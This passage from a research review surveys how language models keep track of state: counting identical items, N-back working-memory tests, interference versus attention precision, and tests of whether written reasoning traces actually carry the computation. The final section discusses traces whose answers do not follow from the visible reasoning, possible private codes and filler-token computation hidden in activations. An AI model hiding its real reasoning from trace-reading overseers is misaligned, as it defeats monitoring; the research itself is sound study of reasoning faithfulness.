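| Find the nodes a given number of steps away | 31.6% | 33.4% |

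For the first task, the question tells the model which connections matter, so it can pick them out as it reads. In the second, the connections that matter at step two depend on what the model finds at step one, and the question doesn't reveal them. Placing the model's earlier reasoning before the list, so that it had some of these intermediate results while rereading, raised the score on the second task to 58.8 percent. Placing the same reasoning after the list gave 41.8 percent. Knowing what to look for before reading can therefore help a model even when it is free to reason at length before answering, at least with very long inputs.

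Other studies found the opposite effect because they moved the question to the front without repeating it at the end. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested 21 models on multiple-choice questions about a passage. Accuracy averaged 69.3 percent when the passage came first and 54.5 percent when the question and options came first, about the same as with no passage.

The position of the options explains much of this gap. When they come before the passage, the model processes them without knowing what the passage says and has to do all the comparing at the end. Repeating the options after the passage recovered 8.2 points, and letting the models reason in writing halved the gap. The experiment moved the question and the options together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of an early question.

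*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, changing only the question's position. Four of the five models did worse with the question first, and one of them answered "yes" to everything. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that repeating the whole prompt improved 47 of 70 test results and worsened none when the models did not reason first. Repetition lets the model read the prompt a second time with the question already in view.

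None of these studies used the boxes task. A fair test using it would end every text with the real question and vary only the opening, which would be either the same question or one about a different box. Better results with the matching question would fit both a model that gathers facts when asked and one whose summary is too small to cover all seven boxes. Equal scores would favour a full running record only if the task was hard enough to leave room for improvement.

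## How far can a model keep a count that no token records?

In the box and shuffle tasks, every event has its own sentence, which a model can go back to. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan (2026) removed most of that help by asking models how many times a letter occurs in a sequence such as "a, a, a, a, a" and telling them to reply with a single integer.

When a model counts a run of identical letters, every letter changes the answer, and no token states the total so far. Notes help less here than in tasks such as tracking the contents of boxes, where a note can name the sentence it belongs to ("after the watch goes into Box 1"). If a model writes "50 so far" in its reasoning, it still has to find the fifty-first "a", which looks exactly like the fiftieth and has the same neighbours. The model has to carry a total along the sequence or combine information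 from all the letters at the end.

### Fitting a capacity

Dai and Fan queried each model at successive lengths, starting from one item, and scored each reply as exact or not. They did not use the first error as the limit, because in 284 of their 296 scans the model gave an exact answer at some greater length. They instead looked for the cut that best divides the record into a mostly right stretch and a mostly wrong one. If the cut comes after *k* of *n* lengths, with $c_1$ exact answers before it and $c_2$ after, the log-likelihood is

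$$\ell(k) = c_1 \ln p_1 + (k-c_1)\ln(1-p_1) + c_2 \ln p_2 + (n-k-c_2)\ln(1-p_2)$$

where $p_1 = c_1/k$ and $p_2 = c_2/(n-k)$, and the fit requires $p_1 > \tfrac12 > p_2$. The counting capacity is the length at the best cut, roughly where exact answers stop being the majority.

Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627, reached by Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, and the catalogue does not include the flagship models released since. The median rose from 35 items for models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026, a 1.6-fold increase, while the median advertised context window grew about 80-fold, to a million tokens. The 2023 figure comes from only four models. Measured from 2024, capacity doubled and context windows grew about eightfold, a smaller gap. Progress was also uneven, with Claude Opus 4.6 reaching about 620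 items and Opus 4.8 at most 133.

Fitting two flat stretches to accuracy produces a step whether or not there is one, and exact scoring gives no credit for an answer that is off by one. Dai and Fan therefore don't claim that counting stops at a point. When they pooled five repeat scans per model, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent over a median of 26 lengths, about a tenth of the capacity. This decline is gradual, but much steeper than independent slips would produce. If a model had the same small chance $\varepsilon$ of a slip at every item, its accuracy at *n* items would be $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If it was right half the time at 100 items, its accuracy would be 80 percent at 32 items and 20 percent at 232.

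The fitted values can differ by 20 to 30 percent between two scans of the same model, so small differences between models mean little. Some of the larger capacities may also come from models writing out their counts. In a follow-up test with reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its count in 400 of 460 replies, although it was told to return only an integer.

According to *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024), a transformer can count how often a token occurs if its vectors grow in proportion to the length of the text, and probably can't if their size is fixed and the text keeps growing. Large models use vectors of thousands of numbers, which puts the theoretical limit far above 50 items, so failures on a few dozen items must have some other cause.

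### Errors of exactly 100

Of the 47 errors Gemini 3.7 Flash made beyond its capacity of about 360 items, 32 were exactly 100 too low. This was also the main error when Dai and Fan had it write the number as spaced digits, and it made up half the errors when they asked for words. When they asked only for the last digit, the model was right in 233 of 240 trials, with up to 479 items. It seems to lose a whole hundred and count the remainder correctly. Because the model reasons before it answers, it may lose the hundred in its written reasoning. Gemma 4 26B, which answered immediately, was exactly ten too low in 11 of its 49 errors.

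Such errors are distinctive enough to identify a model. Dai and Fan scanned eight Claude models offered by a reseller. All eight had capacities of 460 to 480 and gave identical answers at nearly every length, although the genuine models' capacities range from 92 to 622. The operator confirmed that it was serving a single Claude model under all eight names.

The choice of symbol and separator also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 370 items with commas between them and 42 with section signs (§). A tally that ignored the form of the items would not change like this, and the number of tokens per item explained almost none of the variation. The ranking of models was fairly stable, however. In a test of 16 commercially served models with 11 encodings, differences between models accounted for 77 percent of the variance in the logarithm of capacity and encoding for 6 percent, with the rest due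 to noise and effects specific to one model and one encoding. Among six open-weight models with similar capacities, encoding accounted for 30 percent and the model for 39. Counting capacity can therefore separate a strong counter from a weak one, but each model's capacity depends on the encoding.

### State that a note can name

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, after checking from the token counts that the setting had taken effect. The median change in capacity was zero, and half the changes were between a loss of three items and a gain of seven. Sixteen of the reasoning runs ended because the model reached its output limit. Quadrupling the limit for those runs raised the median change to a gain of one item.

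In the largest group of wrong traces, the model wrote out its own copy of the sequence and counted that. In one trace, it reached 1,000 before writing that it had only simulated counting and still had to count the actual string. In 434 of 697 wrong traces, the final answer did not follow from the visible reasoning.

For comparison, Dai and Fan gave three models sequential tasks in which each step has its own wording. In the pointer chain, each word points to another, and the model reports the number attached to the last one. In the running total, it applies a list of increases and decreases. In the state machine, it follows a table of transitions through a stream of words.

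| Task | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count identical items | 89 | 115 | 352 |
| Pointer chain | 299 | over 320 | over 320 |
| Running total | over 320 | over 320 | 276 |
| Four-state machine | over 320 | over 320 | over 320 |

In each of these tasks, a model can write down the current value and determine which line comes next. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra got at least about three times as far in them as they could count. The tests stopped at 320 steps, below Gemini's counting capacity, and Gemini's running total failed sooner than its count, so only the other two models show this difference.

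A larger experiment separates the effect of having a state that is easy to name from the effect of writing it down. Four objects start at four locations, a list of swaps moves them, and the model must say where one of them ended up. Without reasoning, models typically handled about a tenth as many swaps as items they could count, so an easily named state did not help when they could not write it down. Among 13 models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning let 12 follow longer lists of swaps, by a median factor of 4.6, but raised counting capacity by a factor of only 1.07. The 4.6 is rough because several reasoning runs hit the output limit or had no clear boundary.

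Counting items that differ from one another looks more like the swaps. Shan, Hu and colleagues (*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, 2026) scattered up to 20 records through long passages and asked models how many there were. Reasoning improved accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points in all 12 groups of models. Without reasoning, median accuracy in thousand-token passages fell from 100 percent with three records to 30 percent with ten and zero with twenty. Attention patterns in two of the models suggest why. Without reasoning, the models attended to all the records at once when they answered. With reasoning, they found the records one by one as they listed them, which is possible when each record has its own content.

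Identical items are easier to count if the model can write a number beside each one. Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025), in *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*, had models either count a given list or produce a list of a given length. When told to use markers or numbers, even the open-weight models did well at producing lists, where each number sits next to its item. They were much less accurate at counting a list in the prompt, even with the same instructions. No model counted systematically without being told to.

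### Counting during another task

If counting and other kinds of tracking draw on one limited resource, a second task should make counting fail at a shorter length. Dai and Fan put another problem before the sequence and asked for both answers. The two controls were filler of matched length, with its answer printed in the prompt, and a passage followed by a simple question. They scanned each condition five times.

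| Added material | Gemini 3.7 Flash: mean capacity | Claude Sonnet 5: mean capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 357 | 95 |
| Filler of matched length | 324 | 88 |
| Passage with a question | 367 | 85 |
| Pointer chain | 332 | 63 |
| Rule applied to a row of digits | 387 | 87 |
| Rule applied to a grid of digits | 291 | 84 |

Claude Sonnet 5 lost a third of its capacity when it also followed a pointer chain, though it followed the chain correctly every time. Gemini's drop with the grid was no larger than the matched filler could explain. In the first round of single scans, the row rule seemed to reduce both models' capacity by about a third, but that effect disappeared on repetition.

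One clear drop in one model is weak evidence for a shared resource. Claude Sonnet 5 failed at 62 to 64 items in all five pointer scans, but it also failed at 63 or 64 in two scans without a pointer chain. The chain may have made an existing weakness show up more often, rather than using up capacity. Three open-weight models provided no further evidence because they could not solve the row and grid problems, and in two of them the controls alone shortened the count. An earlier version of the paper reported that reasoning and coding questions disrupted counting in GPT-5.4 mini more than a second count did. If the shared resource were a store for running totals, the second count should have interfered most.

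Abilities that draw on a shared resource might also be correlated. Counting capacity correlates with the research organisation METR's estimates of how long a task a model can complete, after controlling for general capability (a partial correlation of 0.74 over 24 models). But Dai and Fan found this correlation by screening 66 benchmarks, and they could not establish that counting capacity improves predictions of a model's METR score.

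### Inside the open models

Dai and Fan trained linear probes on six open-weight models that answered immediately. Within each model's capacity, the probes could estimate the count at every depth they examined. Just beyond it, the estimate from the earliest layer still rose with each added item in all six models, though barely in one, while the estimate from the last layer fell in all six. The early layers therefore kept a rough magnitude that did not reach the output. Beyond capacity, no layer's probe gave the exact count more than 11 percent of the time, which was worse than the models' own answers.

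The researchers then tested whether a model uses a count that it carries. They replaced the activations at the last eight to twelve items of one sequence with those from a longer sequence, left the text unchanged, and added three new items. If the sequences had 20 and 30 items, a model that went back to the text would answer 23, and one that continued from the transplanted state would answer 33. GPT-OSS 20B gave the donor sequence's count plus the new items in 10 of 13 cases, Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20, and GPT-OSS 120B in 7 of 18. Writing a sequence's own activations back changed nothing. This is good evidence that these three models carry a running count, at least over a few dozen items.

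The same transplant also worked, less strongly, on swaps in Gemma 4 26B. After it, the model placed objects at the donor's locations in 28 to 59 percent of questions, compared with 13 to 39 percent after a sham edit. The model still correctly reported the first swap, where the two histories differed. With reasoning on, it recovered by rereading the swaps in the text and gave the true location in 38 of 39 cases. The swap results look unlike those for the boxes, where probes mostly failed to find a table of what each box contained.

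### Is repetition the problem?

Long runs of one symbol are unusual text, so failures on them might reveal little about how models keep state. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026) offers some support for this concern in text-to-speech systems. From six repetitions upward, the systems rendered varied text of matched length exactly right 94.3 percent of the time, while their score on repeated items fell from 40.5 percent at six repetitions to 6.8 percent at 32. But those systems produce sounds rather than report a total, and Hou and colleagues found identical items only slightly harder to count than varied ones.

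When Dai and Fan mixed the target letter with other items as a check, immediate answers were right only 10 to 48 percent of the time, at counts the same models handled easily in uniform sequences. In a uniform sequence the count follows from the length, so a model may be judging length rather than adding up items, and mixing removes that shortcut. Probes could read count and length separately in the mixed sequences, but a probe trained on uniform sequences did not work on mixed ones. Some of the measured capacity may therefore apply only to uniform sequences.

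Other studies trace errors in counting short lists to layers near the output. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models to count ten copies of "apple". Three of them each gave the same wrong number every time, either 8 or 14, although probes could read the true count from their activations. Attention did not collapse onto a few of the copies. The feed-forward step in a late layer replaced the right answer with a wrong one, and disabling that step changed the output. Putting commas between the words corrected the answers of two of the three models.

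Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, found similar errors on lists of 3 to 15 mostly ordinary words. Qwen 2.5 32B tended to answer with an even number, so it was always right with ten items but right 5 percent of the time with eleven. When Llama 3.1 70B was wrong, it nearly always counted too few. All seven models did better on lists of random strings, which had about four times as many tokens per item. When a model answered wrongly on these short lists, a probe of its activations still recovered the true count 85 to 96 percent of the time. By contrast, beyond the capacities that Dai and Fan measured, their probes seldom found the exact count in any layer.

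## When a model confuses items, has it lost them or misread them?

When the items in a task differ, a wrong answer often shows which item the model used in place of the right one, whereas a miscount of identical letters doesn't show which letter the model missed. Psychologists have long studied how people confuse items, and researchers have adapted their tests to find out why language models confuse items that are still in the context.

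### The N-back task

In the N-back task, a person or model reads a stream of letters and indicates whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. The table shows a worked example of a short 2-back stream.

| Letter | Letter two back | Correct answer | Answer under a 1-back rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | none | no match | no match |
| K | none | no match | no match |
| B | B | match | no match |
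| R | K | no match | no match |
| K | B | no match | no match |
| K | R | no match | match |

The last two letters are lures, which repeat an earlier letter at the wrong distance. The fifth letter repeats the K three back, and the sixth repeats the K one back. People make most of their false alarms on lures.

People find the task hard because each letter vanishes and they have to keep a changing list in mind. A transformer can still attend to every letter when it answers, so it can't have forgotten one in the human sense. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) found that six open models could repeat 50 digits in order with at least 99 percent accuracy, whereas people typically manage about seven. The same models scored 68 to 89 percent on 2-back, where people score about 91.

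### A small memory or an easier task?

Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5 sequences of 24 letters, one letter at a time. Eight letters in each sequence were matches, so a model that always answered "no match" would be right 67 percent of the time. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure, and the researchers relied on sensitivity, or $d'$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

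$H$ is the hit rate, the share of true matches that the model labels as matches, and $F$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of non-matches that it labels as matches. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If the two rates are equal, $d'$ is zero. With 80 percent hits and 20 percent false alarms, it is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, and halving the false alarms raises it to 2.12.

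GPT-3.5's $d'$ dropped sharply from 1-back to 3-back, reaching about 1. Gong and colleagues took this as a capacity limit of about three, similar to people's. The decline remained when they told the model after each letter whether it had been right, and when they prompted it to reason step by step. But their prompt told the model to write its reasoning after the answer, too late to help with that answer.

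A model could also get the same scores by doing a different task. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) had models name the letter they were comparing with the current one, in replies like "k and a are different". The named letter shows which distance the model used. Every model they tested was perfect on 1-back. On 2-back, Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 99 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 51 percent, and Qwen 1.5 14B 9 percent, because Qwen nearly always named the previous letter. A person who did that would seem to have misunderstood the instructions.

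Gemma 2 27B at first followed the 2-back rule but was using the 1-back rule more often by about halfway through the sequence. Hu and Lewis suspected that its own mistakes caused the shift, since each wrong reply stays in the context as an example. When they filled the earlier replies with answers that fitted the 1-back rule, the model became more likely to keep giving 1-back answers. Much of the apparent memory limit in such a model is therefore a failure to keep to the instructed task.

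A tester can detect this drift even if the model answers only "match" or "no match", by scoring the same answers against every rule. In the table above, a model that had drifted to 1-back would miss the third letter, reject the fifth and accept the sixth. A model that was trying to follow the 2-back rule but confused neighbouring positions might accept both the fifth and the sixth. Tests should therefore include some lures that match the letter N−1 places back and others that match the letter N+1 places back.

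Log-probabilities allow a finer check. In *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a version of the task in which an X moves around a grid. For each grid, they subtracted the log-probability of "no match" from that of "match", then tested how well the difference identified repeats from one, two and three steps back. It identified repeats from one step back best, whichever distance the instructions specified.

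Misunderstanding the task can't explain every decline in accuracy. Hu and Lewis tested Llama 3.1 70B on tasks up to 10-back. At 10-back, it named the right letter 57 percent of the time, or 72 percent after seeing worked examples of every easier version. On tasks up to 9-back, the model gave the highest probability to letters at the instructed distance, so it understood the task and still made more mistakes as N grew. Models did better on 2-back and 3-back when they recited the last N letters before each answer, and even the weakest ones did.

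### Imprecise attention or interference?

Two explanations remain when a model understands the task but still confuses items. On the precision account, it fails to single out the right position. A neighbouring position that scores almost as high as the target gets some of the attention weight, so the model partly reads the neighbour's letter. A neighbour whose score is lower by $\delta$ gets $e^{-\delta}$ times the target's weight, or 37 percent as much when $\delta$ is 1.

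This account comes from *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024), in which Gong and Zhang trained very small transformers on the task. During training, attention gathered on the position N back. When N was larger, attention was more spread out and accuracy was lower. Gong and Zhang warned that their simplified model isn't straightforward to compare with large pretrained ones.

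On the interference account, attention finds the target, but the letters of other recent items also influence the decision. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* that a two-layer transformer can learn to solve working-memory tasks perfectly, while a varied set of pretrained models made errors biased towards recent items. These models represented several items in an entangled form, and suppressing information about the items' content improved performance.

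Both accounts predict that performance falls as N grows and that errors cluster on lures. Average attention weights don't distinguish the accounts either. They can peak at the target while leaving some weight on its neighbours, and they don't show where the model attended on the trials it got wrong.

### Attention on the trials that went wrong

Gong, who also led the two 2024 studies, compared the accounts directly in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026), which tested 15 pretrained models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The prompt showed the correct answers to earlier letters so that models could not build on their own mistakes. The instructed rule was usually the one that best fitted their answers, but median $d'$ still fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back. On 2-back, the models typically said "match" to 79 percent of lures next to the target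 and 4 percent of other non-matches.

Using activation patching, Gong identified the attention heads that mattered most for the task and recorded where they attended when a model missed a true match. In the median model, they favoured a position next to the target on 16 percent of misses at 2-back and on 7 or 8 percent at 3-back and 4-back. So on most misses, the heads were attending to the target. But in the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, attention was off target on 68 percent of misses at 2-back and 51 percent at 3-back. Gong notes that the chosen heads matter less in larger models, which spread the task over more heads.

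In more than 90 percent of false alarms on lures, by contrast, a neighbouring position got more attention than the target, as the precision account predicts. Gong argues that this is normal for heads that search for the current letter, since on a lure trial that letter is at the lure. The model's error would then be accepting the lure as a match, although its activations contained enough information to tell lures from true matches.

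The strongest evidence comes from changing the computation. Gong sharpened attention by multiplying the scores of the top three heads by 1.5, which would cut the neighbour's share in the example above from 37 percent to 22. Separately, Gong removed half of the letter-identity information from every earlier item except the target.

| Intervention (2-back to 4-back) | Median change in $d'$ |
|---|---|
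| Sharpen the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half the letter information from all non-target items | +0.60 |
| Remove random information of the same size | −0.03 |
| Replace the output of the top ten heads with its average | −0.93 |

Removing distractor content raised $d'$ in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. At 2-back and 3-back, it typically cut the false-alarm rate from 23 to 9 percent and barely changed the hit rate. For Qwen2.5-14B at 3-back, $d'$ rose from 1.60 to 3.38.

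The gain of 0.60 is weaker evidence against the precision account than it looks. If attention strayed to a neighbour, blurring the neighbour's letter would also make the mistake less harmful, so both accounts predict some improvement. The intervention also gives the model a hint, because it leaves the target unblurred. The failure of sharpening is therefore stronger evidence, but it is also limited, because sharpening increases a lure's share of attention when the lure already gets more than the target.

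Together, the results favour interference as the explanation for missed matches in most of these models, but the evidence is less complete for false alarms on lures and for the largest model. Gong also found a narrow case that fits the precision account. Transformers with one attention layer get worse as N grows, whereas two-layer ones with suitable position codes do well at every N, because the first layer can fetch the earlier letter and the second can compare it with the current one.

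### Which changes to the text could tell them apart?

Gong concludes that behaviour alone can't show whether a model retrieved the wrong item or misused the right one. That is true of the standard scores, which both accounts explain equally well. Changing the distractors gives more information, though how much depends on the change.

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapted a test of proactive interference, in which earlier material interferes with recalling newer material. A model reads a stream of updates, such as successive blood-pressure readings of 120, 128 and 125, and has to give the latest value. With 46 categories that each received between 3 and 400 updates, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. Wrong answers were usually values from just before the latest one when there were few updates, but as the number grew, they came from much earlier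 in the stream or in some cases had never appeared in it.

Longer streams also contain more text, so Wang and Sun kept the stream the same and varied how many of the 46 categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two and under 5 percent accurate with all 46, which shows that length alone doesn't cause the failures. But the model also had to write more answers, and each category still had the same number of outdated values, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of those values.

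Telling a model to forget earlier updates to a category raised accuracy by less than ten points, and the errors then clustered on values from just before that instruction. Inserting a fake exchange into the stream, in which the user asked for the current values and the assistant answered, worked much better. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. The old values were still in the context, so the improvement came from how the model used them.

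Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models the same kind of stream and asked for either the first value in each category or the latest. At 300 updates, accuracy averaged 25 percent on first values and 3 percent on latest values, and every model scored lower overall on latest values. Of the wrong answers about latest values, 56 percent were other values from the same category. Chattaraj and Raj argue that two mechanisms are at work, but concede that behavioural data can't rule out a single mechanism. The layout also favours first values, because they sit together at the start of the stream, while the latest values are scattered among outdated ones near the end.

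Neither result separates the precision account from the interference account, because both accounts predict more confusion when there are more similar items. Testing for an effect of recency is a more promising way to separate them. In a 4-back task, lures two and six places back are equally far from the target. If the only problem is that attention spreads equally to positions on either side of the target, the two lures should cause about the same number of false alarms. If recent items affect the decision more strongly, as the errors Xiong and colleagues found suggest, the lure two places back should cause more. A model that had drifted to a 2-back rule would also accept that lure, so a tester would first have to check the answers against the other rules.

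Replacing some distractors with digits could also help separate the accounts, since it keeps every position the same but makes those items hard to mistake for the current letter. Interference should then fall. But these heads attend partly by content, so the digits would also change where they attend, and a precision account could predict the same gain. Numbering the lines is the closest textual equivalent of sharpening attention, because it makes positions easier to tell apart without changing the letters. A large gain would favour the precision account, unless the model was using the numbers to look up the answer in a new way.

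Changing the items can easily alter the amount of interference, as the grid experiments show. Models did better on larger grids, although there were more places to track. Gong and colleagues guessed in 2024 that larger grids caused less interference, and Liang and colleagues found support for this on 1-back. The X returns to a recent position less often on a larger grid. On grids of four by four and above, the model separated matches from non-matches less well when a non-match repeated a recent position. Performance improved with grid size even though the text-only Qwen2.5-7B could state where the X was on only 55 percent of the largest grids, compared with 80.5 percent of the smallest.

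Any such test would need to be hard enough that current models make mistakes. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) reports near-perfect scores on ten memory tasks, including 1-back to 3-back, for nine models ranging from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Long streams of updates leave more room for errors, but models differ widely on them. In Chattaraj and Raj's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 was almost as accurate on the latest value as on the first, while OpenAI's o1 had one of the highest scores for first values and one of the lowest for latest values.

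## Does the written reasoning hold the state?

Written reasoning let most models follow much longer lists of swaps, but it hardly changed how far they could count identical items. A model that writes a long trace may depend on it, or may have already computed the answer. To find out which, researchers change the trace and check whether the answer changes.

### Notes that work without explaining

Levy and colleagues describe text generation as one function applied repeatedly. If $S_0$ is the user's input and $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, each step produces one token and joins it to the end of the sequence:

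$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

Each forward pass of a language model can do only a limited amount of computation, so the model has to write the partial results of a long calculation into the sequence.

Their example is the Catalan numbers, where each number depends on all the earlier ones:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}, \qquad C_0 = 1$$

A program that appends one number per step writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It needs the first five numbers to compute 42, but the list doesn't explain how it did so. A second program computes two numbers per step and writes only the second, so its list is 1, 5, 42. A third adds ten to each number it writes and subtracts ten when it reads, so its list is 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. All three programs work, but the second omits half its results, and a reader would misunderstand what the third writes.

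These examples show what programs can do. Levy and colleagues leave open how often language models do anything similar, and suggest that training on ordinary text may push models towards using words with their usual meanings.

The argument also allows for activations to hold some of the state, because those at earlier positions can contain results that no token spells out. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that each added token increases the model's capacity by a small, fixed amount, regardless of its content. Experiments with meaningless tokens show that this increase can matter a good deal.

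### Five ways to change a trace

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning traces short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased them and replaced them with dots. Resampling, in which the model writes a new sentence at a chosen point, came later. Under the written-state account, an altered value should carry through to the answer, but under the carried-forward account it should not. The predictions below for the other four changes follow from the accounts' definitions. For the carried-forward account, they assume that the model worked out the answer before reaching the changed part.

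| Change | Carried-forward | On-demand | Written-state | Deferred-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short | Answer stays the same | As good as one pass over the problem allows | Answer fails if a needed value is missing | Answers vary until the text names one |
| Paraphrase | No change | No change | No change, unless the words are a private code | Little change |
| Replace with filler | Little loss | May help, by giving the model more positions to work in | Falls to the level without reasoning | Answers vary |
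| Resample a sentence | Little change | Little change | Answer changes if the new sentence holds a different value | Odds shift if the new sentence favours another option |

### Altering a value

Zhu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on long multiplication and on finding the path through a grid of numbers that gives the largest total. The model struggled with three-digit by three-digit multiplication when it answered directly, and it failed on larger numbers. It was almost always right when it wrote out the steps.

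A model trained on traces stripped of words such as "carry" and "digit", with only numbers and symbols left, did about as well as one trained on the full traces. Replacing each line of digit work in multiplication with one special token, which encoded a digit and its carry, also made little difference. On four-by-five grids, where each special token had to store a larger number, accuracy fell by 9 percent. Packing two neighbouring grid cells into one token made the model do up to three times as much work between tokens, and it almost always got the larger numbers wrong. How much a model must write therefore depends partly on how much it can compute between tokens.

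To test whether the model used its notes, Zhu and colleagues replaced one number in a trace, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In 8493 × 7, the carry after the first digit is 2. When they changed it to 4, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, the error that the new carry implies. The model could have gone back to the problem and ignored the altered carry, but it used the altered carry instead, so this result favours the written-state account over the on-demand one.

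The swap worked less often in multiplication than on grids. The most common reason was that the model takes a shortcut on easy products, usually when multiplying by 0 or 1. In one trace, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was working out 7967 × 1000. The next digit changed as expected, but the product didn't. In other failures, the model added the partial products wrongly or miscopied them. It may well have used the altered value before making these errors, so a failed swap doesn't always mean that the model ignored the value.

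This is good evidence that a model can use its notes as variables. But Zhu and colleagues trained the model on traces in one fixed format, in which every line followed from earlier ones. A general model reasoning in its own words might depend less on its notes.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Researchers can find out what a model would answer partway through its reasoning by ending the reasoning early and supplying the opening words of an answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this after every sentence of the reasoning in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32 percent of queries, and after the last change the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. Stopping early cut about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by 2 percent.

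Many of the questions needed little reasoning. In about half of the multiple-choice questions, a single pass over the question was enough to produce the model's answer, which was the same with no reasoning as it was after every sentence of reasoning.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite case, keeping only traces where the model was wrong without reasoning and where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. In these traces, confidence usually jumped at one sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. For GPT-OSS 20B, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13 to 23 percent of the tokens in Gemma 4 26B and after 43 to 68 percent in GPT-OSS 20B.

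They then changed numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's traces on competition mathematics problems, by at most five in either direction, and asked for the answer again.

| Share of numbers changed | Original answer kept, changes before the boundary | Original answer kept, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The model evidently relied on the numbers it wrote before the boundary. It also used the later numbers, since 28 percent of the answers changed when half of those numbers were wrong. Scalena and colleagues' conclusion that the later sentences have little or no influence is therefore too strong. The comparison is also uneven, because the first condition deleted everything after the boundary, while the second left all the earlier reasoning intact.

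*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested some apparently dispensable steps by replacing each with text of the same length from another problem's trace, rather than cutting anything. This lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while the same replacement at a neighbouring step lowered it by 2.0. Most single steps therefore matter little, including ones that a truncation test would not identify as dispensable. The exception was a logic benchmark in which each step depends closely on others, where the replacement lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

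### Paraphrase and filler

If a trace is a private code, a faithful paraphrase should destroy the code while keeping the ordinary meaning. But a trace often contains the same fact several times. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) compared paraphrasing a single step with deleting it or replacing it with "Let me think..." and dots, and found that the effects on the answer were highly correlated. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps. If deleting a step doesn't change the answer, the fact that paraphrasing it doesn't either is no evidence about how the model uses the words.

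Another possible test is to give the trace to a different model. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) does this with ten progressively longer portions of each trace. If the trace is written in a private code, it should be useless to the second model.

Unlike a paraphrase, filler that is the same for every question, such as a string of dots, can't record anything about a particular question, so any working specific to that question has to be in the activations. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered directly. Newer models can benefit from it. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics problems from 45 to 51 percent without any written reasoning.

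Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger gains in two open models. The largest gains came on chains of equations. For example, if *ab* is 51 and *da* is 2*ab* − 21, what is 3*da* − 79? The model has to find that *da* is 81 before it can calculate the answer, 164.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
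| Last letter of a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler placed before the question didn't help, which fits the idea that the model uses the extra positions to work on the question. Brauer and colleagues tested this idea with pairs of sums that added the same number to different facts. They copied the cached keys and values at the filler positions from the first sum's run into the second's. With 100 dots, the answer to the first sum rose from 96th to 11th in the second run's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer 13 percent of the time. On the equations, it did so 6 percent of the time. The activations at the dots therefore influenced the answer, though they seldom determined it alone.

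An accuracy gain without such a transplant is weaker evidence. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models and found that filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, the task and the filler. Qwen3-235B still gained on some multiplication problems when the filler couldn't attend to any earlier text, so the filler must have helped there without the model using it to work on the question, perhaps by changing positions or attention patterns. *Think Fast* (2026) pooled results across many benchmarks and found practically no effect, although repeating the question helped GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models somewhat.

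### Why resampling is better than editing

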